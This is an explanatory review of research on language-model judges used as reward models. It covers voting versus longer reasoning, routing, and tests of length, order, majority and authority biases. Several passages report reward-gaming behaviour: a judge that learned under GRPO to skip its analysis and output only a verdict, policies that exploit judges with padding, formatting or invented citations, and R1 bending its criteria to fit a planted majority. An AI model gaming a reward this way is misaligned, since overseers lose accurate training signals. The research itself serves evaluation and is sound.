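The table gives average scores over RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB. All the judges start from Gemma-2-27B and use the same training data where their designs allow it. The second column shows scores for a single judgment, with the model always picking the most probable next word. In the other columns, the model picks words with some randomness, because otherwise every vote would be identical.

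| Judge | Most probable wording | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Critique-out-Loud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM, imitation stage only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filter | not applicable | not applicable | 72.0 | 72.8 |

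Liu and colleagues measure gains from a single random sample, and report that 32 votes add 3.1 points, or 4.9 with the filter. But random sampling lowers DeepSeek-GRM's score by two points. Compared with a single judgment in the most probable wording, 32 votes add only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter. Eight votes add 0.7 points to the fully trained judge and 0.5 to the one trained only by imitation, so there is little evidence that reinforcement learning makes a judge better at voting. The pairwise judge gains nothing on this measure, and Critique-out-Loud gains 0.1. Liu and colleagues explain that Critique-out-Loud's critiques vary a lot between samples, but the scores its reward layer gives them hardly change.

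With eight filtered votes, the 27B judge scored 89.8 on RewardBench, while a 671-billion-parameter version that judged once scored 88.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that voting can work better than making the model bigger. However, the larger models were trained to imitate only 50,000 sampled judgments, without the reinforcement learning stage, so the smaller judge had an advantage in this comparison.

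### Why votes level off

Voting helps if the judge's mistakes vary from sample to sample. Take a judge that is right 65% of the time, and suppose that each judgment is an independent draw. With five votes, the majority is right if at least three are:

P(3 right) + P(4 right) + P(5 right) = 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

Suppose instead that the judge is always wrong on the same 35% of pairs, perhaps because it prefers lists and the wrong answer in those pairs has one. Taking five votes then leaves accuracy at 65%, because the judge repeats the same mistakes. Real judges fall between these two cases. The table includes a judge that is always right on half of the pairs, always wrong on a quarter, and right 60% of the time on the remaining quarter, which also comes to 65% overall.

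| Judge that is right 65% of the time | 1 vote | 5 votes | 31 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 65% | 76% | 96% |
| Same 35% of pairs always wrong | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Mixture | 65% | 67% | 72% |

With unlimited votes, the mixed judge would reach 75%, because voting helps only on pairs where a single judgment is usually right. On the other pairs, it makes a wrong verdict more likely. For example, if a judge detects an error in 40% of its judgments, a majority of five will detect it only about 32% of the time.

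DeepSeek-GRM looks much more like the mixed judge than the independent one. If its errors were independent, 31 votes would raise its accuracy above 95%, but it reached only 71.0%, so most of its mistakes must recur from sample to sample. The results on each test set give some idea of what those mistakes are. The last row is a scalar model that the researchers trained from the same starting model.

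| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, most probable wording | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| 32 votes, filter keeps 16 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| 32 votes, filter keeps 1 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |

On correctness, 32 votes add just 0.6 points, and the scalar model beats them by more than 6 points without generating any text. DeepSeek-GRM does worst on a set of short programming problems, where it picks the correct program 50.1% of the time with one judgment and 49.9% with 32, no better than guessing. When Liu and colleagues gave the judge the known right answer to each question, its accuracy over the whole correctness half rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. So the judge could compare an answer with a known solution well enough, but it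 often couldn't produce the solution itself, even when asked repeatedly.

The filter helps more than extra votes do, but its help may not come from the judge's reasoning. As the filter keeps fewer judgments, accuracy moves toward the scalar model's, rising on correctness and falling on RMB. One would expect this if the filter, itself a scalar model trained on labels, scores the answers as well as the critiques. The filtered vote would then partly combine a reasoning judge with a scalar one. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

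A stronger judge may gain more from voting. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models as judges of answers about images. Nine doctoral students spent 289 hours comparing answers on one criterion at a time, such as factuality or clarity. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it agrees with the students on every criterion, so scores are low. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed on about 70% of individual criteria for open-ended tasks but on every criterion for only 32.8% of pairs.

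When several samples voted on each criterion, o4-mini's score rose from 32.8% to 37.1%, and its score on reasoning tasks rose from 53.2% to 57.9%. GPT-4o had similar gains, but the other models in the voting test showed no consistent trend, possibly because voting helps less when a judge is barely better than chance. Five independent votes would raise a judge that is right 70% of the time to 84%, but would raise one that is right 54% of the time, like the 7B Qwen model in this test, only to 57%. Xiong and colleagues also discarded pairs on which three strong judges had agreed. Verdicts probably vary most between samples on the close calls that remain, so voting might add less on ordinary pairs.

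### One long analysis

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, compared voting with longer reasoning directly. They started from an 8B Llama 3.1 chat model and about 6,000 pairs with human preference labels. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, judged each pair ten times, each time reasoning at length and then writing a short explanation of its conclusion. They trained one 8B judge to imitate the short explanations and had it vote 16 times. They trained another, Think-RM, to imitate the full reasoning. From the ten attempts at each pair, they used the longest reasoning that reached the labeled verdict, and they then trained Think-RM further with GRPO.

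One of Think-RM's analyses concerns an equilateral triangle with corners at (0, 0), (a, 11) and (b, 37), where the task is to find ab. One answer gave 315 and the other 363. The judge began by checking the steps in the answers, suspected a mistake, and then tried another method. Rotating (a, 11) by 60 degrees around the origin has to give (b, 37), which means:

a/2 − 11√3/2 = b and a√3/2 + 11/2 = 37

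The second equation gives a = 21√3, and the first then gives b = 5√3, so ab = 21 × 5 × 3 = 315. A judge that writes only a paragraph of conclusions has to guess which derivation is sounder, and it would still be guessing if it wrote 16 such paragraphs.

The table compares the 8B judges. Token counts are the average number generated per verdict, totaled over all 16 votes when a judge used voting.

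| Judge | RM-Bench | Tokens | RewardBench | Tokens | HelpSteer3 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 68.3 | none | 78.1 | none | 71.9 | none |
| Short analysis, once | 67.5 | 401 | 78.3 | 453 | 72.0 | 411 |
| Short analysis, 16 votes | 68.6 | 6,341 | 79.3 | 6,767 | 72.2 | 6,529 |
| Think-RM, imitation only | 75.2 | 3,229 | 85.4 | 2,267 | 71.5 | 1,588 |
| Think-RM | 75.1 | 1,799 | 86.4 | 1,423 | 73.3 | 1,125 |

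Taking sixteen votes adds about one point at most. Think-RM beats the sixteen-vote approach by 6.5 points on RM-Bench while generating less than a third as much text. Its lead is largest on math (72.3 against 60.4) and chat (66.4 against 59.7), and smaller on safety (91.5 against 88.8). On code it scores 54.7 against 53.3, and both are close to guessing. Longer reasoning seems to help an 8B model with math it can do, but the model still can't find most bugs.

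On HelpSteer3, whose labels record human preferences, Think-RM leads by only about a point. In a variant where the judges also predicted how strong the preference was, 16 votes scored slightly higher than Think-RM, 72.0 to 71.4. J1's training also did little to improve its agreement with human choices. But HelpSteer3 resembles the data these judges trained on, which could explain why they all score about the same.

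Length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Reinforcement learning cut the length of Think-RM's analyses on RM-Bench by almost half without really changing accuracy, so a lot of the text it had learned to imitate was unnecessary. But a version trained on the shortest correct analyses did worse on every test set than one trained on the longest. The longest analyses probably contained both more checking and more repetition, and later training kept the useful part.

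### A second pass

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that long analyses often go wrong because they cover too many criteria too briefly. They found that on two parts of RM-Bench, one reasoning judge, Reward Reasoning Model, wrote a little about each of many criteria and not much about the ones that mattered, which they call judgment diffusion. Their own judge, Branch-and-Rethink, has to choose which criteria to focus on before it analyzes in depth.

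In its first pass, the model picks a few criteria (2.5 on average) from a fixed list of nine, such as factual accuracy, logical reasoning and safety, and notes possible problems in each answer. In its second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and ranks its priorities by type of task. For accuracy-driven tasks, correctness comes before clarity, and for creative ones, matching the user's intent and being original come first. In the cat example, it might pick factual accuracy, note that one answer says "entanglement" and the other "superposition", and spend the second pass deciding which term is right.

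Jiao and colleagues trained Branch-and-Rethink with GRPO, penalizing wrong verdicts and, much more heavily, any output that skipped the required format. Without the format penalty, the judge learned to drop the analysis and output only its verdict, so in their setup the reward for a correct verdict was not enough to keep the judge reasoning.

Branch-and-Rethink averages 82.6 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB with its 8B version and 84.2 with its 14B version, compared with 81.2 for the 32B RM-R1, which learned from written analyses. Some of this lead may come from the starting model, since Branch-and-Rethink uses Qwen3 and RM-R1 uses the older Qwen 2.5. Comparisons between versions of the same judge are more informative. Without the second pass, the 14B judge lost 3.7 points on RMB because it gave too much weight to small flaws found in the first. When the second pass had only a general instruction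 to think again, accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points. Combining both passes into a single instruction also lowered accuracy.

Jiao and colleagues trained versions with one to four passes, and the version with two was the most accurate on all three test sets. They suspect that a judge that keeps checking starts to find errors that aren't there or drifts away from the question, but they did not test this. Asking the same model to check again is a bit like voting, in that each pass draws on the same knowledge, but later passes also read the earlier ones, so a false suspicion in one pass can grow in the next.

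### Where thinking doesn't pay

The benefits of longer reasoning can be uneven. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that reasons at great length, on only 300 RewardBench pairs because of the cost. It scored 95.6% on the reasoning section, the highest of any judge in their comparison, while the much smaller DeepSeek-GRM scored 83.8% with a single judgment. But R1 scored only 73.3% on safety, against 88.0% for DeepSeek-GRM, and 84.9% overall, against 86.0%.

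Liu and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning does not significantly improve a general-purpose judge. The overall difference is too small to support that, since a sample of 300 has a standard error of about two points. The safety gap is harder to dismiss, but DeepSeek-GRM was trained as a judge and R1 was not. Which requests a model should refuse is partly a matter of convention, which a judge can learn more easily from labels than by reasoning.

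A cleaner test compares the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, none specially trained as a judge. On JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, thinking improved accuracy most on math and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

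Zhang and colleagues also read through individual cases to see why. Thinking helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the intermediate steps of a proof. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, as with many short factual questions, because the quick verdict was already right. It did harm when the judge broadened the question to include irrelevant considerations. For example, a user might ask for the boiling point of water at sea level, and one answer might give it correctly in a sentence while another gives a wrong figure and a paragraph on altitude. A judge that decides to reward "broader context" could choose the wrong answer. Because this analysis is qualitative, it shows that these things happen but not how often.

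Larger models had less to gain from thinking. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two modes was right, since the choice of mode matters only on those pairs. That share shrank from the 1.7B model to the 8B one because the larger models' quick verdicts were more often correct. This is compatible with the *Multi-Crit* result that voting helped the strongest models most, because voting helps only when a model is usually right to begin with, while thinking can supply a solution that a small model would otherwise miss. But 8B is still a small model, and the trend may not continue on harder pairs, where even large models' quick verdicts are often wrong.

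Learning to reason can also make a judge less flexible. Xiong and colleagues tested three 7B models that other researchers had trained with GRPO on math and chart problems. The models had become better at solving such problems, but when judging reasoning tasks, they were less likely than their starting model to recognize that one answer could be better on one criterion and worse on another. Xiong and colleagues think that training the models to find a single right answer weakened their ability to recognize trade-offs, which matters when choosing between a brief answer and a thorough one.

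### Paying for thought only where it helps

Jiao and colleagues measured how long different judges take per comparison on two H100 graphics processors. The accuracy column shows the average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Judge | Kind | Seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | Scalar | 0.015 | 73.9 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 0.25 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1, 7B | One analysis | 5.1 | 73.9 |
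| RM-R1, 32B | One analysis | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 8B | Two passes | 9.5 | 82.6 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | Two passes | 15.9 | 84.2 |

The 7B RM-R1 takes 340 times as long as the 7B scalar model for the same average accuracy. The 8B Branch-and-Rethink scores 3.8 points higher than the best scalar model here but takes 38 times as long. Training a policy can require many verdicts. Judging a million pairs one after another would take the 70B scalar model about three days and the 8B Branch-and-Rethink about 110 days. Developers shorten both times by processing many pairs at once, but the ratio would still be large.

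Jiao and colleagues reply that a noisy reward can destabilize training, so a slower and more accurate judge may be worth the extra time, and that developers can run the judge separately from the policy's updates. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the inefficiency of generative judges limits their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Voting has an advantage in speed because the samples can run in parallel, so eight take little longer than one if enough processors are free. A long analysis has to be generated in sequence, so Think-RM's 1,799 tokens would probably take longer than 16 short votes, even though they use less computing.

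Zhang and colleagues propose to think only on the pairs where it is likely to change the verdict for the better. Their system, RACER, is a router, a small network that reads a numerical summary of the prompt and both answers and decides whether the judge should think or answer directly. It aims for the highest accuracy that keeps the average cost within a budget, where one unit is the cost of a direct answer. Ignoring some deliberate randomness in its choices, the rule for each pair comes down to:

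think if P(right with thinking) − P(right without) > λ × (extra cost of thinking)

Here λ is the amount of accuracy the router will give up to save one unit of computing, and training raises it until average computing use fits the budget. Suppose λ is 0.02 and a verdict takes five units with thinking and one without. The router should then choose thinking only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 8 percentage points. It should choose thinking for a kind of math problem that the judge gets right 60% of the time without thinking and 85% with it, but not for a safety question where the figures are 88% and 89%.

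Zhang and colleagues trained RACER on 40,000 pairs, half from Skywork and half from math and coding collections. On new pairs of the same kinds, it matched and often beat a judge that always thinks, with about half the compute. It can beat constant thinking because thinking sometimes turns a right verdict into a wrong one. For the 4B model, raising the budget from two units to three added 1.2 points of accuracy, and a fourth unit added nothing. On the three benchmarks, which RACER had not trained on, it also beat a judge that thought equally often but on randomly chosen pairs. With a budget of four units, it beat three other routers there by about 0.6 to 1.1 points.

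The number of extra tokens that thinking uses varies so much between kinds of prompts that a router can easily exceed its budget. With the 4B model, thinking used 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct answer on one collection of safety prompts and 11.2 times as many on a collection of general chat. To guard against this, RACER's training gives more weight to pairs where the router does badly or uses many tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained one version on the safety prompts, with extra weight only on pairs that used many tokens, and tested it on a collection where thinking used more. It stayed within budget but was less accurate than versions trained without this weighting.

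RACER predicts from the text whether thinking will help, without measuring how unsure the judge is, and it learns this from labels. About half of its training pairs come from Skywork, where answers with lists win more often than answers without them. Suppose a quick verdict matches the label by picking the list, while a thinking judge finds an error in the list and disagrees. The router then learns that thinking doesn't help on such pairs. Jiao and colleagues suggest using the judge's uncertainty to decide when to look again. This would rely less on labels, but a judge that is consistently swayed by lists would not be uncertain about them.

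## Does thinking make a judge less swayed by length, format and order?

A judge can become more accurate without becoming less biased. For example, it may learn to solve more math problems, which raises its label accuracy, but still prefer lists when there is nothing to calculate. Researchers therefore test for bias directly by changing something that should not affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict changes.

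### How researchers measure a bias

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assembled tests for twelve biases, and several later studies build on them. The judge compares two answers once as they are and once after a single change. For some biases, a language model pads the worse answer with words that add nothing, rewrites an answer in a cheerful or angry tone, or attaches an invented book citation. For others, the researchers change the judge's instructions, which might now claim that 90% of people prefer Assistant B or mention that one assistant loves eating pasta. To test for position bias, they swap the two answers.

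The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is altered. It needs a baseline, because a judge may change its verdict between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the unaltered pairs twice as well. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the six judges they tested, kept 81.8% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places and 85.6% when nothing changed, so the order accounts for about 4 points. Adding a false majority opinion lowered the rate to 63.8%, about 22 points below the baseline. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), who later reran these tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this gap from the baseline the excess.

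Across the six judges, 88% to 98% of verdicts stayed the same after padding, but only 61% to 79% did after a false majority was introduced. But the padding test used math and science questions, with one answer deliberately written to be worse, while the majority test used preference pairs, whose answers are often closer in quality. Ye and colleagues suggest that a bias has less effect when one answer is clearly better, so padding may have looked harmless in 2024 partly because the pairs were easy.

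A changed verdict can also be a better one. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the bias sensitivity rate, the share of initially right verdicts that become wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs. After someone pads the wrong answers, 12 right verdicts become wrong and 2 wrong ones become right. In total 14 verdicts changed, so the robustness rate is 86%. Accuracy falls by 10 points, and the bias sensitivity rate is 12/80, or 15%. If 5 verdicts would have changed on a plain rerun, the excess is 95 − 86 = 9 points. So two studies could report quite different numbers for the same behavior.

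Lukassen and colleagues also found that the 2024 data always showed the better answer first. A judge that simply preferred the first answer would have looked accurate, so they shuffled the order.

### One model with thinking on and off

The strongest evidence that thinking reduces bias comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with thinking on and off. Both modes received the same prompts, and every RewardBench pair appeared in both orders.

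Thinking raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7%, mostly through gains on the hard chat pairs (60.1% to 78.8%) and the reasoning pairs (77.1% to 96.1%). On a multilingual version of the test covering 23 languages, the average rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. The exceptions were safety, where a written list of criteria worked better than thinking (95.3% against 87.7%), and the 0.6B model, which stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety pairs even with thinking.

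The 4B model needed about 1.8 times as many arithmetic operations with thinking as without. Showing it seven solved examples instead took 8.2 times as many and added only 4.5 points of accuracy. Thinking probably lengthens the wait for a verdict by more than a factor of 1.8, because the model writes its analysis one token at a time.

Jayarao and colleagues then tested the 4B model for bias on 1,000 sampled pairs. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same after each change, averaged over question types.

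| Change | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| False majority opinion | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Claim about which system or expert wrote an answer | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Claim about the writer's social group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Worse answer padded | 73.9 | 83.5 |

In the tests other than padding, thinking raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same from 83–91% to 91–94%. Thinking helped most against padding, but padding still changed about one verdict in six, the weakest result of any test. The researchers ran the padding test only on questions with verifiable answers, where a judge has the best chance of noticing that the longer answer is wrong.

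Thinking helped more on some types of question than on others. When the answers swapped places, it raised consistency on reasoning pairs from 76.4% to 96.4%, but consistency on ordinary chat was 95.25% with or without it. Jayarao and colleagues write that thinking helped by 5 to 12 points on hard chat pairs whatever the bias, but in their results it lowered consistency on those pairs from 85.7% to 83.7% when the prompt included a claim about who wrote an answer. This pattern makes sense if thinking helps mainly where there is something to verify, since a judge that knows the right result has a reason to pick the same answer wherever it appears.

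There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Jayarao and colleagues report no baseline from rerunning the unaltered pairs, so some of the improvement may come from verdicts that are steadier in general. A judge can also be consistent because it relies on a surface feature that the test didn't change. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in RewardBench's math pairs, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box while the rejected one doesn't. A judge that always picked the boxed result would give the same verdict when the answers were swapped or when it was shown a false majority.

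### Reasoning models and their plainer relatives

Five months earlier, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) had reached a less favorable conclusion in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family that doesn't reason at length. They also compared a distilled 70B reasoning model based on Llama 3.3 with Llama 3.3 itself, and included GPT-4o. Each model judged pairs from four preference datasets and answered ten-option multiple-choice questions in math, chemistry, history and psychology.

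The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a false majority or a fake authority backs a wrong answer, averaged over the four datasets of each kind.

| Planted claim | Llama 3.3 | Reasoning model from Llama | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, preference pairs | −36.5 | −27.8 | −32.5 | −20.5 | −7.3 |
| False majority, factual questions | +0.5 | −3.0 | −3.3 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
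| Fake authority, preference pairs | −0.8 | +3.0 | −0.3 | +2.5 | +5.3 |
| Fake authority, factual questions | −13.8 | −19.8 | −22.0 | −11.3 | −6.5 |

When a false majority backed the wrong preference answer, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning relative in both of Wang and colleagues' matched comparisons. On one dataset, R1 fell from 73% to 37%, while V3 fell from 70% to 25%. Wang and colleagues still conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion, and R1's drop is their most striking example. The reasoning models did lose far more than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o doesn't reason at length either. On this evidence, the choice of model family matters more than whether the model reasons.

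Fake authority is a clearer case of a reasoning model doing worse. The Llama-based reasoning model lost about 20 points of accuracy on factual questions, compared with about 14 for Llama itself. On history questions, the reasoning model's accuracy fell from 61% to 29%. Wang and colleagues read some of R1's analyses and found that when R1 was unsure of the facts, a cited expert could lead it to abandon a correct first judgment.

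The results for order are also mixed. On the preference pairs, R1 was right 70% of the time when the better answer came first and 81% when it came second. The researchers attribute this to training on text in which a long deliberation leads to a final answer, so the last thing R1 reads looks like the conclusion. But V3 had a much larger gap, 55% against 89%, so it's hard to attribute the preference to long reasoning. Irrelevant sentences did less harm to the reasoning models. In the dataset where distraction mattered most, adding a remark such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" to the better answer lowered R1's accuracy by 12 points and V3's by 30. Wang and colleagues found that text with no real content can also win a judge's approval.

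Small differences in this study mean little, because R1's accuracy on unaltered chemistry questions was 76% in the majority experiment and 95% in the distraction experiment.

### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement comes partly from the kinds of questions used. The 4B Qwen model gained most from thinking on problems with checkable answers, and a false majority lowered R1's score by only 2 points on factual questions but by about 20 on preference pairs. Thinking seems to protect a judge when it can work out the right answer itself.

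A false claim about what most people prefer is also an odd test on preference pairs, because if 90% of people really did prefer answer B, that would be good evidence about the label. A judge that trusts the claim is gullible, but its inference is reasonable. Wang and colleagues found that R1's analyses began with the model's own assessment, then mentioned that the majority disagreed, and gradually changed the criteria until they fit the majority view. More thinking gave the model more room to make this shift.

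Where researchers plant the cue also matters. A majority opinion or a note about an assistant's hobbies is a statement in the prompt, outside the answers, that the judge can accept or reject. The label in *The Silent Judge* (2025) that marked an answer as new, and made judges more likely to choose it, is the same kind of cue. Extra length or an emotional tone is part of the answer itself, so if a judge favors it without being told that it counts, the preference probably comes from training. In the examples Wang and colleagues print, all the planted statements are outside the answers, while the only change Jayarao and colleagues made to the text of an answer was padding.

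When a judge is used to train a policy, cues inside the answer are the greater danger, because the policy can easily make its answers longer, add headings or cite books that don't exist. The policy doesn't write the judge's instructions, so it can't insert a false claim there that most people prefer its answer. Developers can deal with order effects by having the judge compare each pair in both orders.

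### Length and style in newer tests

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges on both kinds of cue, using answer pairs from HelpSteer3. For cues inside the answers, a language model added a surface feature to the rejected answer and removed it from the preferred one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped those where it no longer agreed with the human label. The table gives the bias sensitivity rate for six of the judges, where lower is better.

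| Judge | Length | Formatting | Invented citation | Order | False majority | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 25.4 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 45.8 | 21.7 | 22.2 |
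| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar) | 12.5 | 22.2 | 3.5 | not tested | not tested | 11.4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps, and they cite the first three judges. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't count among the reasoning models, has almost the same overall rate as o4-mini. The reasoning models did much better than Kimi on order and somewhat better on majority opinion. On length, o4-mini and R1 did much worse, losing 30.5% and 22.5% of their correct verdicts, while an 8B scalar model lost only 12.5%. The study doesn't compare the same model with and without thinking, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of model size and training data.

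The length test is also imperfect. Only 291 of the original 500 pairs passed Gemini's check. Shortening may have made many preferred answers worse, or Gemini may itself have favored the longer versions. Some flipped verdicts in the remaining pairs could still be reasonable reactions to missing information.

Judges differ in their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and two other judge models preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer was instead a truncated version of the longer one, every judge chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Subtracting a fixed amount for length therefore can't fix the bias, because it would make some judges penalize answers for being complete.

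RM-Bench also tests whether a judge favors style over substance. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the correct answer is longer or more formatted in Easy pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted in Hard pairs, and both answers have the same style in Normal pairs. *AdaJudge* (2026) also reports the Normal level separately. A judge that scores 95 on Easy, 75 on Normal and 55 on Hard relies heavily on style, while one that scores 76, 75 and 74 does not, yet both average 75.

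Averages can thus hide whether a judge sees past style. Jiao and colleagues use RM-Bench to test whether their two-pass judge resists verbosity and position bias, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), on training generative reward models, reports the judge's accuracy by subject, averaged over the levels. RM-R1's lead of 3.7 points over a judge trained to give only a verdict is also an average, so it could come from seeing past style on the Hard pairs or from solving more math at every level.

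The newest judges seem to have mostly overcome the order effect. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues gave the 2024 tests to seven judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The five judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. For comparison, the researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which read the pair and return a probability for each option without writing anything. All eight changed verdicts with the order, and several sided with the answer that a majority was said to prefer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

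This comparison only weakly favors judges that write before they decide, because the two kinds also differ in training and often in size. The prompt asked the writing judges for only a short explanation. The decision models were more biased than the 2026 judges but more consistent when given the same prompt twice.

### Warnings, second looks and a bias detector

Thinking alone leaves some biases in place, so researchers have tried directing the judge's thinking at those biases. Wang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt on one preference dataset and on the chemistry questions: a warning about each of the four biases, a general request that the judge check its own reasoning for bias, and five solved examples per bias.

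The five models averaged 47% accuracy when a false majority was planted in the preference pairs. The warning raised this to 66%, the self-check to 57% and the examples to 74%. The models had averaged 64% without any false majority, so the examples did more than cancel the bias. In the published examples, the planted statement always supports a wrong answer, so the judges may have learned to choose against the majority. That would lead them to the wrong answer whenever the majority was right.

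In chemistry, the false majority had not lowered average accuracy, but the self-check still raised it from 50% to 58%, which looks more like better problem-solving than less bias. Fake authority had lowered accuracy from 55% to 39%. The warning brought it back to 53% and the self-check to 55%. Neither the warning nor the self-check changed the average results for order by more than 4 points. Wang and colleagues report that the self-check suits reasoning models especially well, but these models gained clearly more from it than the others only with a false majority on preference pairs (12 points against 8). In the other three tests with a majority or an authority, both kinds of model gained about the same.

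A judge may be poor at finding its own bias, so *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to detect it. The detector reads the question, the answers, the judge's verdict and the judge's name, then writes an analysis that ends with a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased. If it is yes, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

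To train the detector, Yang and colleagues altered pairs to sway judges through length, order, a false majority or emotional tone. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the original pair but wrong on the altered one. A larger reasoning model wrote analyses of these verdicts, and the researchers kept about 1,670 that reached the correct conclusion. They then fine-tuned reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to imitate these analyses.

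The gains were largest for length. In that test, the right answer to a math problem was just the final number, about 2 tokens, while the wrong answer was a full solution of about 139. With the 8B detector, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.2% to 92.0%. A warning in the prompt helped far less, raising Llama 3.1 70B from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%. For the other biases, the average gains over eight judges were 9.9 points of accuracy for false majorities, 8.5 for tone, and 7.2 points of consistency for order. The detector's written reasons also mattered, since GPT-4o reached only 76.4% on the length test when it received just the yes or no.

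But the results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the detector did more than remove a bias. With the detector, the judge was right on 92% of the altered pairs but right on both versions of a pair only 44% of the time. So it was right on at most 52% of the unaltered pairs (the 44% plus the 8% it got wrong after the change), and removing the bias should have returned it to about that level. The detector may have solved the math itself and passed on the result, or it may have pushed the judge toward the short answer, which was correct in every altered pair. Yang and colleagues saw the second shortcut in detectors they trained to output only yes or no. The full detector also helped on factual questions, raising Claude 3.5 Haiku from 71.2% to 79.6%, but that test also used length to mislead the judge.

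The detector is given the judge's name, so its reasoning sometimes relies on the judge's reputation. In one case, GPT-4o-mini had chosen the answer that 90% of people supposedly preferred. The detector labeled the verdict biased on the grounds that small models are more likely to rely on outside opinion. The label was correct, but the same reasoning would also count against a small model's correct verdicts. Each check takes about 6.6 seconds and costs about a quarter of a cent, which is little when evaluating a model but adds up in training.

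Zhou and colleagues instead change the judge's training. They generate rejected answers with a surface feature, such as extra length or a confident tone, and use reinforcement learning to train a generative judge on pairs that include them. Quick ratings often lack many such pairs, in which the worse answer looks better but is still labeled as worse. They report lower bias with little loss of general accuracy. However, someone has to list the features in advance, and a policy in training can find one that isn't on the list.

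## Can a judge be more accurate than the ratings it learned from?

Training on pairs in which the worse answer looks better can correct a judge's bias because somebody knows the right labels for those pairs. Most preference data has no such guarantee, because the people who label it are sometimes wrong. A judge trained on their ratings can still become more accurate than they are, as long as their mistakes are occasional and don't form a pattern that the judge learns too.

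### Mistakes with and without a pattern

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 80 pairs the longer answer is better, and the raters choose it every time. In the other 20 the longer answer is worse, but the raters are in a hurry and choose it in 15. Their labels are right on 85 pairs.

A judge that always picks the longer answer matches 95 of these labels, while one that always picks the better answer matches only 85. If training gives +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, as RM-R1's does, the length rule averages 0.90 per pair and the perfect judge averages 0.70. Training on these labels therefore pushes a judge toward the length rule, which is right on 80 pairs, fewer than the 85 the hurried raters got right.

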